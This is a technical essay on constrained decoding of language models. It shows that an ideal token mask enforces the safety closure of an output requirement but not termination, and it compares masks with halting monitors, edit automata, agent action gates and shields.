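# Safety and liveness properties in the constrained decoding of language models

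## Token masks, finished outputs and the two kinds of property

Constrained decoding uses a language model to generate text that meets a formal requirement, such as being valid JSON (a text format for exchanging data between programs) or a query that a database can parse. The model does not need retraining. Separate software reads the text so far, works out which continuations would break the requirement, and removes them from the next random draw. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that the method is widely used in commercial and open-source tools and attributes this to its simplicity.

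*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) describes the method as able to guarantee output that matches a given grammar. How far such a guarantee extends depends on the kind of requirement. In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists studying concurrent programs divided program requirements into safety properties, roughly "this never happens", and liveness properties, roughly "this happens sooner or later". The same division applies to text generation, with one difference that comes from how a language model stops generating.

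### One decoding step

A language model emits text in tokens. A token is usually a fragment of a word, several characters long, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The vocabularies of the three models in Park and colleagues' experiments ranged from 32,000 to about 152,000 tokens. At each step the model takes the text so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The decoder, which is the program around the model, draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. One token in the vocabulary, the end token, adds no text. When the decoder draws it, generation stops, and the text up to that point is the finished output.

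Masked decoding (another name for constrained decoding) adds one operation between scoring and drawing. The software computes a token mask, the list of tokens allowed at this step, and every token off the list gets probability zero. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, write the operation as an addition. The decoder adds 0 to the score of each allowed token and minus infinity to the score of every other, and applies the softmax afterwards. Since *e* to the power of minus infinity is 0, a token $v$ in the allowed set $A$, with score $\ell(v)$, ends up with the probability

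$$q(v) = \frac{e^{\ell(v)}}{\sum_{w \in A} e^{\ell(w)}}$$

The denominator now sums over only the allowed tokens, so their probabilities again add up to 1. This rescaling, called renormalisation, does not change the ratios between those probabilities.

We can illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of six tokens: `[`, `]`, `,`, `7`, `Sure` and the end token. The output must be a JSON list of whole numbers, such as `[]`, `[7]` or `[77,7]`. Suppose the text so far is `[7` and the model computes the scores in the second column.

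| Token | Score | Probability without mask | Allowed after `[7`? | Probability with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| end token | 2 | 0.486 | no | 0 |
| `]` | 1 | 0.179 | yes | 0.422 |
| `,` | 1 | 0.179 | yes | 0.422 |
| `7` | 0 | 0.066 | yes | 0.155 |
| `Sure` | 0 | 0.066 | no | 0 |
| `[` | −1 | 0.024 | no | 0 |

Without the mask, the decoder would stop here about half the time and leave an unclosed list. The mask removes the end token because `[7` is not a finished list, and it removes `Sure` and `[` because no list of whole numbers begins with `[7Sure` or `[7[`. If the decoder then draws `]`, the text is `[7]` and nothing more can follow, so the next mask allows only the end token, which has probability 1 however low its score. If the decoder draws the comma, the next mask allows only `7`, since a JSON list cannot end in a comma.

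Alpay and Senturk state the two rules that the example follows. An ordinary token is allowed exactly when the text with that token added can still be extended to an acceptable output, and the end token is allowed exactly when the text is already an acceptable output.

A mask controls which outputs can occur much more than how often each one occurs. The guarantees in *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) likewise cover what the decoder can emit, not how likely each output is under the model. Alpay and Senturk give a small example with two acceptable outputs, `a` and `ba`. The model begins with `a` in 60% of runs and with `b` in 40%. After `a` it stops with probability 0.1, and after `b` it continues with `a` with probability 0.01. Without a mask, 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 of runs yield `a` and 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 yield `ba`, so if we discard every unacceptable output, `ba` makes up 6.25% of what remains. Under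 the mask it makes up 40%, because both first tokens are allowed and the mask forces everything after them. This difference matters a good deal for the quality of the text but not for what a mask can rule out, since both procedures deliver only acceptable outputs.

### Requirements and prefixes

Formally, a requirement is a set *L* of acceptable finished outputs. *ChopChop* (2025), which describes a programmable framework for such constraints, equivalently uses a yes-or-no test on strings. Examples of requirements are the set of all valid JSON texts, the set of texts that contain no banned word, and the set of texts with at most 50 words.

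The decoder has to act before the text is finished, so the theory uses the term *prefix* for any beginning of a text, from the empty text up to the whole. For example, `[7` is a prefix of `[7]`, but `7]` is not, because it does not start where the text starts.

A *completable prefix* is a partial output that can be continued into a member of *L*. For lists of whole numbers, `[7,` is completable because adding `7]` gives a valid list. The text `[7,,` is not, because no continuation can remove the doubled comma. Park and colleagues use this notion to define the mask, which is 1 for each token after which some completion satisfies the constraint and 0 for every other token. One such completion is enough, even if it is very long and the model gives it almost no probability.

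A set of texts is *prefix-closed* if it contains every beginning of each of its members. The set of texts with at most 50 words is prefix-closed, because cutting a text short never adds words. The set of valid JSON texts is not, since `[7]` is valid and `[7` is not. A rule that bans the letters c-a-t in a row anywhere in the text gives a prefix-closed set. A rule that bans only the whole word "cat" does not, because it allows "catalogue" but not its first three letters.

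If a requirement is prefix-closed, every completable prefix is an acceptable output, so the mask can allow the end token at every step. A JSON mask, by contrast, must exclude the end token at most steps.

### Traces

*L* contains finished texts, but a run may never produce one. In the toy example, the run could draw the comma, then `7`, then the comma again, and so on forever. A *trace* is the whole sequence of tokens from one run. It is either a finite sequence that closes with the end token or an infinite sequence that never contains it. A *property* is a set of traces, the ones that satisfy it. Infinite traces are an idealisation, since real runs eventually hit a limit, but they are needed to describe what goes wrong when a run fails to stop.

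In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) model programs in almost the same way. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of program states, and if the program terminates, they repeat its final state forever. A finished output fits this scheme if its end token is repeated forever.

### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" to the study of program correctness. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. The paper's example of safety is partial correctness, which means that a program given correct input never stops without having produced the correct output. Its example of liveness is termination, which means that a program given correct input will stop. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness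 of Multiprocess Programs*, traces both ideas to Robert Floyd's 1967 work, in which Floyd proved partial correctness and termination for single-process programs. Few multiprocess algorithms should ever terminate, so Lamport needed something more general. He borrowed the names from Petri nets, a formalism for concurrent systems.

A text generator should terminate, so Floyd's original pair of properties applies to it directly. "The run never stops with invalid JSON" is a safety property, and "the run stops" is a liveness property. The ban on a word and the limit of 50 words are prohibitions, so they are safety properties too.

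Plain words only go so far, however. "The answer must name a source" sounds like an obligation and "the answer must not lack a source" sounds like a prohibition, and they are the same demand. Alpern and Schneider gave definitions that do not depend on the phrasing. Their starting point is that the bad thing in a safety property must be irremediable: once it has happened, nothing that comes later repairs it. A *bad prefix* is a finite beginning of a trace after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A property *P* is then a *safety property* if every trace that violates it contains a bad prefix. In symbols, with $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ tokens of the trace $\sigma$ and $\beta$ for a possible continuation:

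$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \beta : \; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

With a limit of 50 words, the fifty-first word completes a bad prefix. With a ban on the whole word "cat", the three letters alone are not yet a bad prefix, because they could continue into "category". A space or the end token after them completes the bad prefix. The ban is therefore a safety property, even though the set of finished texts that satisfy it is not prefix-closed, since it contains "category" but not "cat".

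A *liveness property* is one that every finite beginning can still be extended to satisfy. No finite beginning $\alpha$ is past repair:

$$\forall \alpha \;\, \exists \beta : \; \alpha\beta \in P$$

Termination meets this definition. The end token could still come next no matter how long the text has grown, so no finite text proves that the run will never end.

Alpern and Schneider's definition allows any sequence of states to follow a finite beginning, but in text generation nothing follows the end token. A beginning that includes the end token is already a complete trace, and its only continuation is the empty one. If *P* is a liveness property, that beginning must satisfy *P* as it stands. Every finished output therefore satisfies every liveness property, and only a run that never ends can violate one.

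"The answer names a source" is neither a liveness property nor a safety property. Although it asks for something good to happen eventually, it is not a liveness property, because an answer that ends without a source has violated it permanently. It is not a safety property either, because an endless answer without a source also violates it, even though a source could still have been added at any finite point. It combines a safety property, that the run does not end before a source has appeared, with a liveness property, that the run does not go on forever without one. Alpern and Schneider discuss properties of this form under the name "until", and prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "The run ends with valid JSON" splits in the same way into the safety property that the run never ends with anything else and the liveness property that it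 ends.

Safety and liveness properties also call for different kinds of proof, a connection that Alpern and Schneider (1986) work out in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, a report that became a journal article in 1987. Proving a safety property takes an invariance argument, which shows that some condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. Proving a liveness property takes a well-foundedness argument, which shows that some quantity keeps falling and cannot fall for ever. Constrained decoding has a built-in invariant, stated explicitly in *ChopChop*, that the text so far can always be completed, but the basic loop of scoring, masking and drawing contains no quantity that has to fall.

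### Detecting a violation and preventing one

Runtime verification checks individual runs of a system against a property, using a monitor. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. The verdict is "false" if no continuation can satisfy the property, "true" if every continuation does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Such a monitor typically does not change the program's behaviour, whereas runtime enforcement does. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, describes an enforcer as an intermediary around the system that anticipates incorrect behaviour and counters it before it happens. With a limit of 50 words, a monitor that only detects violations would report the fifty-first word, while an enforcer would keep it from appearing. A token mask is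 an enforcer because it acts before the next token is sampled.

Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2010), in *What can You Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, ask which properties can be verified and enforced while a program runs. A token mask is more limited than most enforcers of programs, because all it can do is rule out tokens at each step on the basis of the text so far. Recent papers on constrained decoding do not fully answer which requirements a mask can guarantee. *Decode-Time Grammars* restricts its guarantee to the decoding procedure and expressly excludes whether generation terminates and whether the generated program means what it should. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) calls a constraint reliable if the text can be completed at every step, and follows most earlier work in ignoring the maximum length of the output. A text that needs another thousand tokens therefore still counts as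 completable, even if the decoder will cut it off after ten.

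## What a token mask guarantees exactly

An ideal mask, one that applies the two rules of Alpay and Senturk without error, guarantees that every output that finishes belongs to *L*. Unless *L* is finite, it does not guarantee that the run finishes. In the terms of runtime verification, the traces that can occur under the mask are the *safety closure* of the requirement, which is the strongest safety property that the requirement implies.

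Alpay and Senturk prove the part about finished outputs. The part about endless runs follows from their two rules, Alpern and Schneider's definition of safety, and some older mathematics on infinite words.

### Finished outputs as infinite traces

We write $\mathsf{end}$ for the end token. If the decoder draws it after the text $w$, we take the trace to be $w$ followed by end tokens forever, written $w\,\mathsf{end}^{\omega}$. Every trace is then infinite, so one definition covers runs that stop and runs that do not. Charlier, Le Gonidec and Rigo (2009), in *Representing Real Numbers in a Generalized Numeration System*, pad finite words with a new letter in the same way so that they can measure the distance between a finite word and an infinite one.

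The property that a user of constrained decoding actually wants is

$$P = \{\, w\,\mathsf{end}^{\omega} : w \in L \,\}$$

*P* contains only runs that stop with an acceptable text, which makes it stricter than a plain prohibition. An endless text without the word "cat" satisfies a ban on "cat", but it is not in *P* because it never stops.

*L* is a set of texts, but a decoder works with tokens, so we count a token sequence as a member of *L* if the text it spells is in *L*. We assume, as *ChopChop* does explicitly, that the vocabulary can spell every text. Otherwise a text could have a completion in *L* but no sequence of tokens that completes it. We also assume that *L* is not empty, since otherwise the mask would have no token to allow at the first step.

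### The traces that get through

The two rules allow an ordinary token $v$ after the text $u$ if $uv$ is completable, and the end token if $u$ is in *L*. After an end token, the mask allows only more end tokens. *Syntax Repair as Language Intersection* (2025), which uses a small language model to propose repairs for code that does not parse, builds its set of allowed tokens by the same two rules.

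An example from *ChopChop* shows how the completability rule works when *L* is not defined by a grammar alone. The output must be a sum of odd integers with an even total. After `1+2`, the mask blocks `+` because every continuation of `1+2+` has the even number 2 as a term. It allows another `2` because `1+22` can still become `1+221`.

A trace is permitted if the mask allows each of its tokens at the step where the token occurs. If a permitted trace contains an end token, the mask allowed that token, so the text before it was in *L* and the trace is in *P*. If a permitted trace contains no end token, every beginning of the trace is completable, because the mask allowed every token. Charlier and colleagues call the set of all infinite words with this property the *adherence* of *L*, written $\mathrm{Adh}(L)$.

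The converse holds too. If $w$ is in *L*, then $w$ itself completes each of its own beginnings, so the mask allows each of its tokens and finally the end token. If every beginning of an endless stream is completable, the mask never had a reason to block any of its tokens. Therefore

$$\text{permitted traces} \;=\; P \,\cup\, \mathrm{Adh}(L)$$

In the sum example, the endless stream `1+2222…` is in the second set. At every step, a final odd digit would complete the sum, but the decoder draws another 2.

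### Why this set is the safety closure

The safety closure of *P*, written $\bar P$, is the smallest safety property that contains *P*. To show that it equals the set of permitted traces, $P \cup \mathrm{Adh}(L)$, we have to check that this set is a safety property and that no smaller safety property contains *P*.

A trace outside $P \cup \mathrm{Adh}(L)$ either stops or runs forever. If it stops, it does so after a text $w$ that is not in *L*, and $w\,\mathsf{end}$ is a bad prefix because only end tokens can follow. If it runs forever, one of its beginnings is not completable. That beginning is also a bad prefix, because no continuation of it can finish in *L* and no endless continuation can have only completable beginnings. Every violation therefore contains a bad prefix, so $P \cup \mathrm{Adh}(L)$ is a safety property.

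For the other half, let *S* be any safety property that contains *P*, and suppose that *S* leaves out some stream $\sigma$ from $\mathrm{Adh}(L)$. By the definition of safety, $\sigma$ has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring into *S*. But this beginning is completable, so some continuation finishes in *L*, and the resulting trace is in *P* and therefore in *S*. This is a contradiction, so *S* contains all of $\mathrm{Adh}(L)$.

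*Safety Liveness Decomposition and Machine Closure*, a post to the mailing list for TLA+ (Lamport's language for specifying systems), reports the general form of this result from a later paper by Schneider. The safety part of a property consists of the property itself and all behaviours whose every prefix can be extended to one that satisfies it. The derivation adds that the two mask rules produce exactly this set.

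There is also a geometric way to see why the endless streams come along. The lists `[7]`, `[7,7]`, `[7,7,7]` and so on are all acceptable, and they share longer and longer beginnings with the endless stream `[7,7,7,…`. Charlier and colleagues define the distance between two different words as $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of their longest common beginning. They prove that $\mathrm{Adh}(L)$ consists of exactly those infinite words that are limits of words in *L*. Under this notion of distance the safety properties are the closed sets, meaning the sets that contain all their limits. Alpern and Schneider credit that characterisation to the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin. (Charlier and colleagues print the closure of *L* as the intersection of *L* and $\mathrm{Adh}(L)$. This must be a slip for the union, since *L* contains only finite words and $\mathrm{Adh}(L)$ only infinite ones.)

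### No other mask does better without losing outputs

No mask can keep out the endless streams without also blocking some traces in *P*. A mask can be any rule that determines the allowed tokens from the text so far. It excludes a trace only by blocking one of its tokens at some step, which also excludes every other trace with the same beginning, up to and including that token. That beginning is a bad prefix, so the set of traces that a mask permits is always a safety property. If the mask permits all of *P*, the set contains $\bar P$, which includes every stream in $\mathrm{Adh}(L)$.

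The ideal mask is thus the strictest mask that excludes no member of *L*. A mask that also forces the run to stop must exclude some members, usually the long ones, as masks that account for a token budget do.

*Decode-Time Grammars* proves a similar result for one constraint, the rule that a program may refer only to names it has already declared. If a mask never allows an undeclared name and never blocks a declared one, then the names it allows at each point are exactly the declared names. The proof shows that each set contains the other, since soundness means every allowed name is declared, and not blocking declared names means every declared name is allowed.

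### The published soundness result

Alpay and Senturk state their guarantee for context-free grammars, which are sets of rewriting rules that can describe nested structures such as brackets within brackets. If the decoder samples every token under a grammar's mask, every sample that ends with the end token spells a text in that grammar's language. Their proof is that each sampled token keeps the text completable, and the mask allows the end token only when the text is already in the language. The proof does not require the grammar to be context-free, so it works for any *L* for which software can compute the mask.

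The conclusion follows from the end-token rule alone. If the decoder can stop only at a member of *L*, then any output it delivers is a member of *L*, even if the mask handles the ordinary tokens badly. *ChopChop* separates the two rules. Its soundness lemma requires only a reliable test of finished outputs, and the paper notes that the lemma holds even when the check on partial outputs wrongly accepts texts that nothing can complete. The purpose of the completability rule is to keep the decoder from producing a partial output that cannot be completed to a member of *L*.

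Alpay and Senturk give a general formula that admits a vocabulary token if the text remains completable after it. Because the end token adds no characters, the formula taken literally would admit it after every completable text, and a run could stop at `[7`. The soundness proof depends on the stricter end-token rule, which they state separately.

The restriction to samples that terminate is the most important part of the statement, and it is easy to overlook. *Decode-Time Grammars* extends the restriction to all mask-based decoding, describing the syntax guarantee as conditional on the run reaching an accepted text. *Lookahead-then-Verify* requires only completability in its definition of a reliable constraint, so a run that adds list items forever still meets the definition.

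Some masks are also guaranteed not to block any valid output. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) covers requirements written as regular expressions, which are search patterns without unlimited nesting. Its mask leaves the scores of allowed tokens unchanged, so the model can still output any token sequence that matches the pattern. With plain sampling, every member of *L* has a positive probability, because the softmax never gives an allowed token probability zero.

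Many decoders, however, use methods other than plain sampling, such as top-*k* sampling, which draws only from the *k* most probable tokens. *ChopChop* proves that, for this method and a closely related one, if the check accepts every completable prefix, constrained decoding can return every valid output that unconstrained decoding could, with at least the same probability. This guarantee fails for deterministic search methods such as beam search, which follows several of the most probable candidates at once. Discarding a bad candidate can let another take its place and change which valid output the search returns.

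### What remains after the safety part

The theorem that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property identifies what the mask leaves undone, because Alpern and Schneider's proof constructs both. The safety property is the closure $\bar P$. The liveness property *Q* contains every trace except those that the closure added to *P*:

$$Q = \text{all traces except } \bar P \setminus P, \qquad \bar P \cap Q = P$$

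The equation on the right holds because removing the added traces from $\bar P$ leaves *P*. To show that *Q* is a liveness property, suppose it is not. Then every continuation of some finite prefix $\alpha$ is an added trace. Deleting these continuations from $\bar P$ removes nothing from *P* and leaves a safety property, with $\alpha$ as a new bad prefix. This contradicts the choice of $\bar P$ as the smallest safety property that contains *P*.

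For finished outputs, the added traces are the streams in $\mathrm{Adh}(L)$. These are also the only endless traces in $\bar P$, so we can replace *Q* by the simpler liveness property "the run stops":

$$P \;=\; \bar P \,\cap\, \{\text{traces that stop}\}$$

The ideal mask fully enforces the safety part, $\bar P$, but does not enforce the liveness part at all unless *L* is finite. Alpern and Schneider give a similar split for programs, in which total correctness is partial correctness plus termination. However, $\bar P$ is stronger than partial correctness. A run that emits `[7,,7,7,…` forever is partially correct because it never stops with an invalid list, but it is not in $\bar P$ because no valid list begins with `[7,,`. A rule that only restricts the end token would allow this run, while the ideal mask blocks it at the second comma.

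A safety part and a liveness part are *machine closed* if every finite prefix that the safety part allows can be extended to satisfy both. The decomposition always gives such a pair when the safety part is the closure, which answers the question raised in the mailing-list post about Schneider's formula. For a masked run, this means that at every step some continuation finishes in *L*, so the run can always still finish correctly, though the mask does not ensure that it will.

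A second theorem in Alpern and Schneider's paper does not carry over to text. They show that, if a program has at least two states, every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties. Their proof extends any finite beginning by repeating one of two states forever. Text cannot be extended this way after an end token, so no combination of liveness properties can exclude an output that stops with broken JSON. The correctness of the text a decoder delivers is therefore purely a matter of safety.

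### When the mask also guarantees an end

*P* is a safety property exactly when it equals its closure, that is, when $\mathrm{Adh}(L)$ is empty. For a finite vocabulary, $\mathrm{Adh}(L)$ is empty if and only if *L* is finite. Charlier and colleagues note this equivalence without proof, but the argument is short.

Suppose *L* is finite, and let *n* be the number of tokens in its longest member. No text of *n* + 1 ordinary tokens is completable, so every endless stream has a beginning that is not completable. This direction requires every ordinary token to add at least one character. Otherwise, a model could endlessly repeat a token that adds nothing, even if *L* contained a single text.

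Now suppose *L* is infinite. Every nonempty member of *L* starts with one of finitely many tokens, so infinitely many members must share a first token $v_1$. By the same reasoning, infinitely many of those members begin with $v_1v_2$ for some token $v_2$. Repeating this step gives an endless stream $v_1v_2v_3\ldots$ in which every beginning is completable. This stream lies in $\mathrm{Adh}(L)$, so *P* is not a safety property.

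This is an instance of Kőnig's lemma, which Dénes Kőnig published in 1927. An infinite tree in which every node has finitely many branches contains an infinite path. Here the nodes are the completable prefixes and the branches are the allowed tokens. The result requires a finite vocabulary, because with infinitely many tokens the set of all one-token texts would be infinite and yet have no endless stream. Real vocabularies meet this condition.

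If *L* is finite, a masked run always stops after at most *n* ordinary tokens, because the mask eventually allows only the end token. The decoder in *Syntax Repair as Language Intersection* has this advantage, since its candidate repairs form a finite language. For the same reason, a deadline turns the liveness property "the run stops" into the safety property "the run stops within 500 tokens", whose bad prefixes are the texts that have grown too long. Finiteness can still be of little practical use. A form with a comment field of up to a million characters has a finite *L*, but a run could take a million tokens to finish.

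Charlier and colleagues prove a sharper version that applies to each point of a run. A finite text is the beginning of some stream in $\mathrm{Adh}(L)$ exactly when infinitely many members of *L* begin with it. For example, a record might have a fixed layout, with a free-text comment followed by a rating from 1 to 5. While the decoder is writing the comment, infinitely many records remain possible, and so does an endless run. Once it closes the comment, only five records remain possible and the run has to stop. If the rating came first, an endless run would remain possible until the decoder closed the comment at the end of the record.

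The number of endless streams that a requirement leaves possible depends on how fast the number of acceptable outputs grows with their length. *Words Avoiding Reversed Factors, Revisited* (Fleischer and Shallit, 2019) combines earlier results into a theorem for regular languages, the sets that a regular expression can describe. If the number of outputs of length *n* grows no faster than some power of *n*, the endless streams are countable, and each of them eventually repeats a single block forever. If it grows faster, there are uncountably many streams. For example, if the output must be a list with one number made of sevens (`[7]`, `[77]`, `[777]` and so on), the only endless stream is `[777…`. If the list may contain several such numbers, separated by commas, the decoder can repeatedly choose between adding a digit and starting a new item, so there are uncountably many streams.

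For languages that are not regular, growth in the number of texts is a poorer guide to the number of endless streams. Charlier and colleagues describe a set of texts over the letters a and b in which roughly the first third of each text consists of a's. The number of such texts grows exponentially with length, but the only endless stream is the letter a repeated forever, because the first b limits how long the text can become. The number of endless streams also doesn't determine how often a model produces one, which depends on the model's probabilities.

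### Balanced brackets

Let *L* be the set of balanced bracket texts, such as `()`, `(())` and `()()`, including the empty text. The depth of a text is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets. A text is completable if no prefix of it has negative depth, because the decoder can then append the missing closing brackets. With a vocabulary of `(`, `)`, the double token `))` and the end token, the mask changes as follows.

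| Text so far | Depth | Tokens the mask allows |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | `(`, end token |
| `(` | 1 | `(`, `)` |
| `((` | 2 | `(`, `)`, `))` |
| `(()` | 1 | `(`, `)` |
| `(())` | 0 | `(`, end token |

Every output that finishes is balanced. But the mask always allows `(`, so it never forces the output to end. In the endless run `((((…`, the depth keeps rising, and the mask allows the end token only at the first step. In `()()()…`, the text is balanced after every second token, but the decoder never selects the end token. In `(()()()…`, the first bracket stays open forever while the decoder opens and closes others. The mask guarantees that no output stops with an open bracket, which is weaker than guaranteeing that every bracket gets closed.

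Fleischer and Shallit's theorem does not cover this requirement, since balanced brackets are not a regular language. We can instead show directly that the endless streams are uncountable. Replacing each zero with `()` and each one with `(())` turns different infinite sequences of zeros and ones into different streams.

### A required word

Let *L* be the set of texts that contain the string "refund". Every text is completable because the decoder can always append "refund", so the completability rule blocks nothing. The mask blocks only the end token, and only until "refund" has appeared.

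The safety closure consists of the finished texts that contain the word and all endless texts, with or without it. A mask for this requirement can keep the model from stopping, but it does not steer the model towards the word. Suppose the model gives the end token probability 0.9, the token `refund` 0.001 and all other tokens together 0.099. After the mask removes the end token, `refund` has probability 0.01 and the others 0.99, so the model will most likely continue with some other token.

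A mask can enforce more of the same obligation inside a strict format. If the output must be a JSON object with a field named `source`, the mask blocks the object's closing brace until the field is there, because no continuation could add it afterwards. The decoder can still keep adding other fields forever without ever adding `source`.

### Common requirements compared

The following table shows the result of applying the two mask rules to each requirement. The last row uses the account of declared names in *Decode-Time Grammars*. The word limit counts any run of letters as one word, however long, so unlike a character limit, it does not make *L* finite.

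| Requirement | What the mask blocks | What it leaves open | Must every run stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of `yes`, `no`, `unsure` | Every token that does not lead to one of the three answers | Which answer the model gives | Yes |
| At most 200 characters | Any token that would pass the limit | Any text within the limit | Yes |
| At most 50 words | The start of a fifty-first word | A last word that never ends | No |
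| The letters c-a-t never in a row | Any token that would complete the sequence | Endless text without it | No |
| Valid JSON | Tokens that no valid JSON text could contain at that point; the end token before the JSON is complete | Endless strings, lists or nesting | No |
| JSON object with a field `source` | The same as for valid JSON; also the closing brace before the field appears | Other fields added forever | No |
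| Contains "refund" | Only the end token, until the word appears | Endless text, with or without the word | No |
| At least 500 words | Only the end token, until the text is long enough | Endless text, even one that never reaches 500 words | No |
| Program that uses only declared names | Undeclared names; tokens that break the grammar; the end token before the program is complete | Endless programs; the wrong choice among declared names | No |

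## Masks compared with monitors that halt, suppress or rewrite

Before token masks existed, *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) derived the same limit to safety properties for mechanisms that monitor a running program and halt it just before it breaks a rule, as firewalls and operating-system kernels do. Later work studied monitors with more abilities, such as holding actions back or adding new ones. A token mask can do neither, but it can prevent something without halting the run because it can leave the model other tokens to choose from.

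### Monitors that halt the program

Schneider argues that any rule such a monitor can enforce must meet three conditions, which together make it a safety property. First, the rule must be a condition on single executions, because the monitor observes only one execution at a time. This excludes most rules about information flow, which compare an execution with others that the program could have had. Second, every extension of a forbidden beginning must also be forbidden, because if the monitor allowed a forbidden beginning that later steps could repair, the program might stop before the repair. Third, the monitor must be able to reject a bad execution after finitely many steps.

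Schneider describes the rules with *security automata*, which read a program's steps one by one and change state after each. If the current state has no transition for the next step, the monitor halts the program. The rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and the second has no transition for sending.

Halting monitors are a poor fit for text because whatever the program has produced when it stops has to be acceptable as it stands. Suppose a model has written `[7,` and is about to add a second comma. A halting monitor can prevent the second comma, but it leaves behind `[7,`, which is not valid JSON. To enforce a ban on the whole word "cat", the monitor would have to halt the model before the letter t, even though the model might have been writing "category". Halting therefore works only if the set of acceptable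 finished outputs is prefix-closed. A mask can handle JSON because it can withhold the end token until the list is complete.

A monitor that can halt a program still cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is the rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because any violation occurs at a finite point, but the monitor cannot prevent the violation by halting the program, since time continues to pass. If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it. Similarly, a mask can enforce a limit of 500 tokens but not a limit of ten seconds, because it does not control how long the model takes to compute each token.

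### Why soundness and transparency lead to safety

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) uses two conditions to define enforcement. *Soundness* means that everything the monitor outputs obeys the rule. *Transparency* means that the monitor preserves executions that already obey it. Soundness alone is not enough for a useful definition, because a monitor that halts every program immediately is sound. Enforcement is *conservative* if it is sound but not necessarily transparent. In *precise* enforcement, the monitor must output each action of a valid execution before it considers the next. *Effective* enforcement allows the monitor to replace a valid execution with an equivalent one, for example by closing a file once instead of twice.

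These definitions assume that the program produces one stream of actions, which we can compare with the monitor's output. A mask changes probabilities instead, but we can make the same comparison using an equivalent procedure. The model proposes a token from its unmasked distribution, and the decoder discards it and draws again until it gets an allowed one. Each allowed token is then chosen with its original probability divided by the total probability of the allowed tokens, the same as after renormalisation. In the toy example with the text `[7`, the decoder would discard 57.6% of first proposals.

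Seen this way, the ideal mask is transparent. If the model's proposals spell a member of *L* and then stop, the decoder passes them all unchanged. But transparency in this sense does not constrain how often each output occurs. In Alpay and Senturk's example, the redraws made `ba` much more common under the mask.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies gates for AI agents that use tools, such as an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. The gate inspects each proposed action before it takes effect, and allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. Theorem 1 concerns rules that at least one execution satisfies. A deterministic gate can enforce such a rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory suffices to recognise which beginnings of an execution are still good. The gate's memory consists of a finite set of states plus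 registers and counters. The theorem also assumes that checks on an action, such as whether an email contains personal data, always return correct answers. Ray treats fallible judges separately.

The proof that the rule must be a safety property is similar to the one for masks. If *P* is not a safety property, some endless trace $x$ violates it without having a bad prefix, as the list `[7,7,7,…` does for JSON. Every finite prefix of $x$ is then also a prefix of some trace in *P*, and the gate cannot distinguish the two traces at that point. A transparent gate must therefore allow every prefix of $x$. It then allows all of $x$, so it is not sound.

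Ray shows that neither randomisation nor the power to substitute actions takes a gate past the safety limit. A randomised gate must allow every beginning of $x$ with probability 1, so it also allows $x$ itself with probability 1. Substitution does not help because a transparent gate must not use it on a compliant stream. Redrawing a token is a substitution of this kind, so a mask's ability to choose among alternatives does not take it past the limit either. That ability does let the mask continue after a rejected proposal.

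### What a mask gains by excluding valid outputs

Mechanisms can enforce more properties if they need not be transparent. Schneider points out that a mechanism that enforces a safety property also enforces every weaker property that follows from it, though the stronger property may forbid harmless executions. Ligatti and colleagues' conservative enforcement even permits a monitor that ignores the program and always produces the same output. Similarly, a mask that allows only `[`, then `]`, then the end token guarantees that every run stops with valid JSON, because every output is `[]`.

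More useful versions set a deadline. Schneider, for example, replaces the rule that nobody is denied a resource forever with a maximum waiting time. To ensure that a text contains "refund", a mask stricter than the ideal one could wait for 50 tokens and then, if the word is missing, allow only the tokens that spell it. Every run would contain the word, but the mask would exclude texts in which "refund" first appears later than that.

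A mask can force the model to produce a required token by a deadline, whereas a halting monitor can only stop the model when the deadline arrives. In Schneider's electronic commerce example, a security automaton can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot prevent the seller from doing nothing. A model cannot do nothing during decoding, because the decoder draws a token at every step and the mask can rule out all but one.

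Any mask that guarantees the word "refund" will appear must set a deadline for it, even if no number appears in the mask's rules. The texts without "refund" that the mask allows form a tree with finitely many branches at each point. If these texts could be arbitrarily long, Kőnig's lemma would give an endless text without the word, and the guarantee would fail. So there is a longest such text, and its length is the deadline. For the same reason, if the set *L* of valid outputs is infinite, a mask that makes every run stop has to exclude infinitely many of them.

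### Shields and supervisory control

Two other fields developed enforcers that restrict choices in advance. A *shield* sits between a learned policy, such as a robot's control program, and the actions it takes. Some shields limit the policy to a list of safe actions, much as a token mask does, while others check the chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe. Ray counts the gates in Theorem 1 as shields. Shields normally rely on a finite model of the environment and a condition that software can check without error.

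A shield's task is harder than a mask's because the environment can also change the state. A robot at the top of an icy slope may have to avoid a step that is harmless in itself, because it could slip, and then no action would keep it safe. In plain text generation, the text changes only when the decoder chooses a token.

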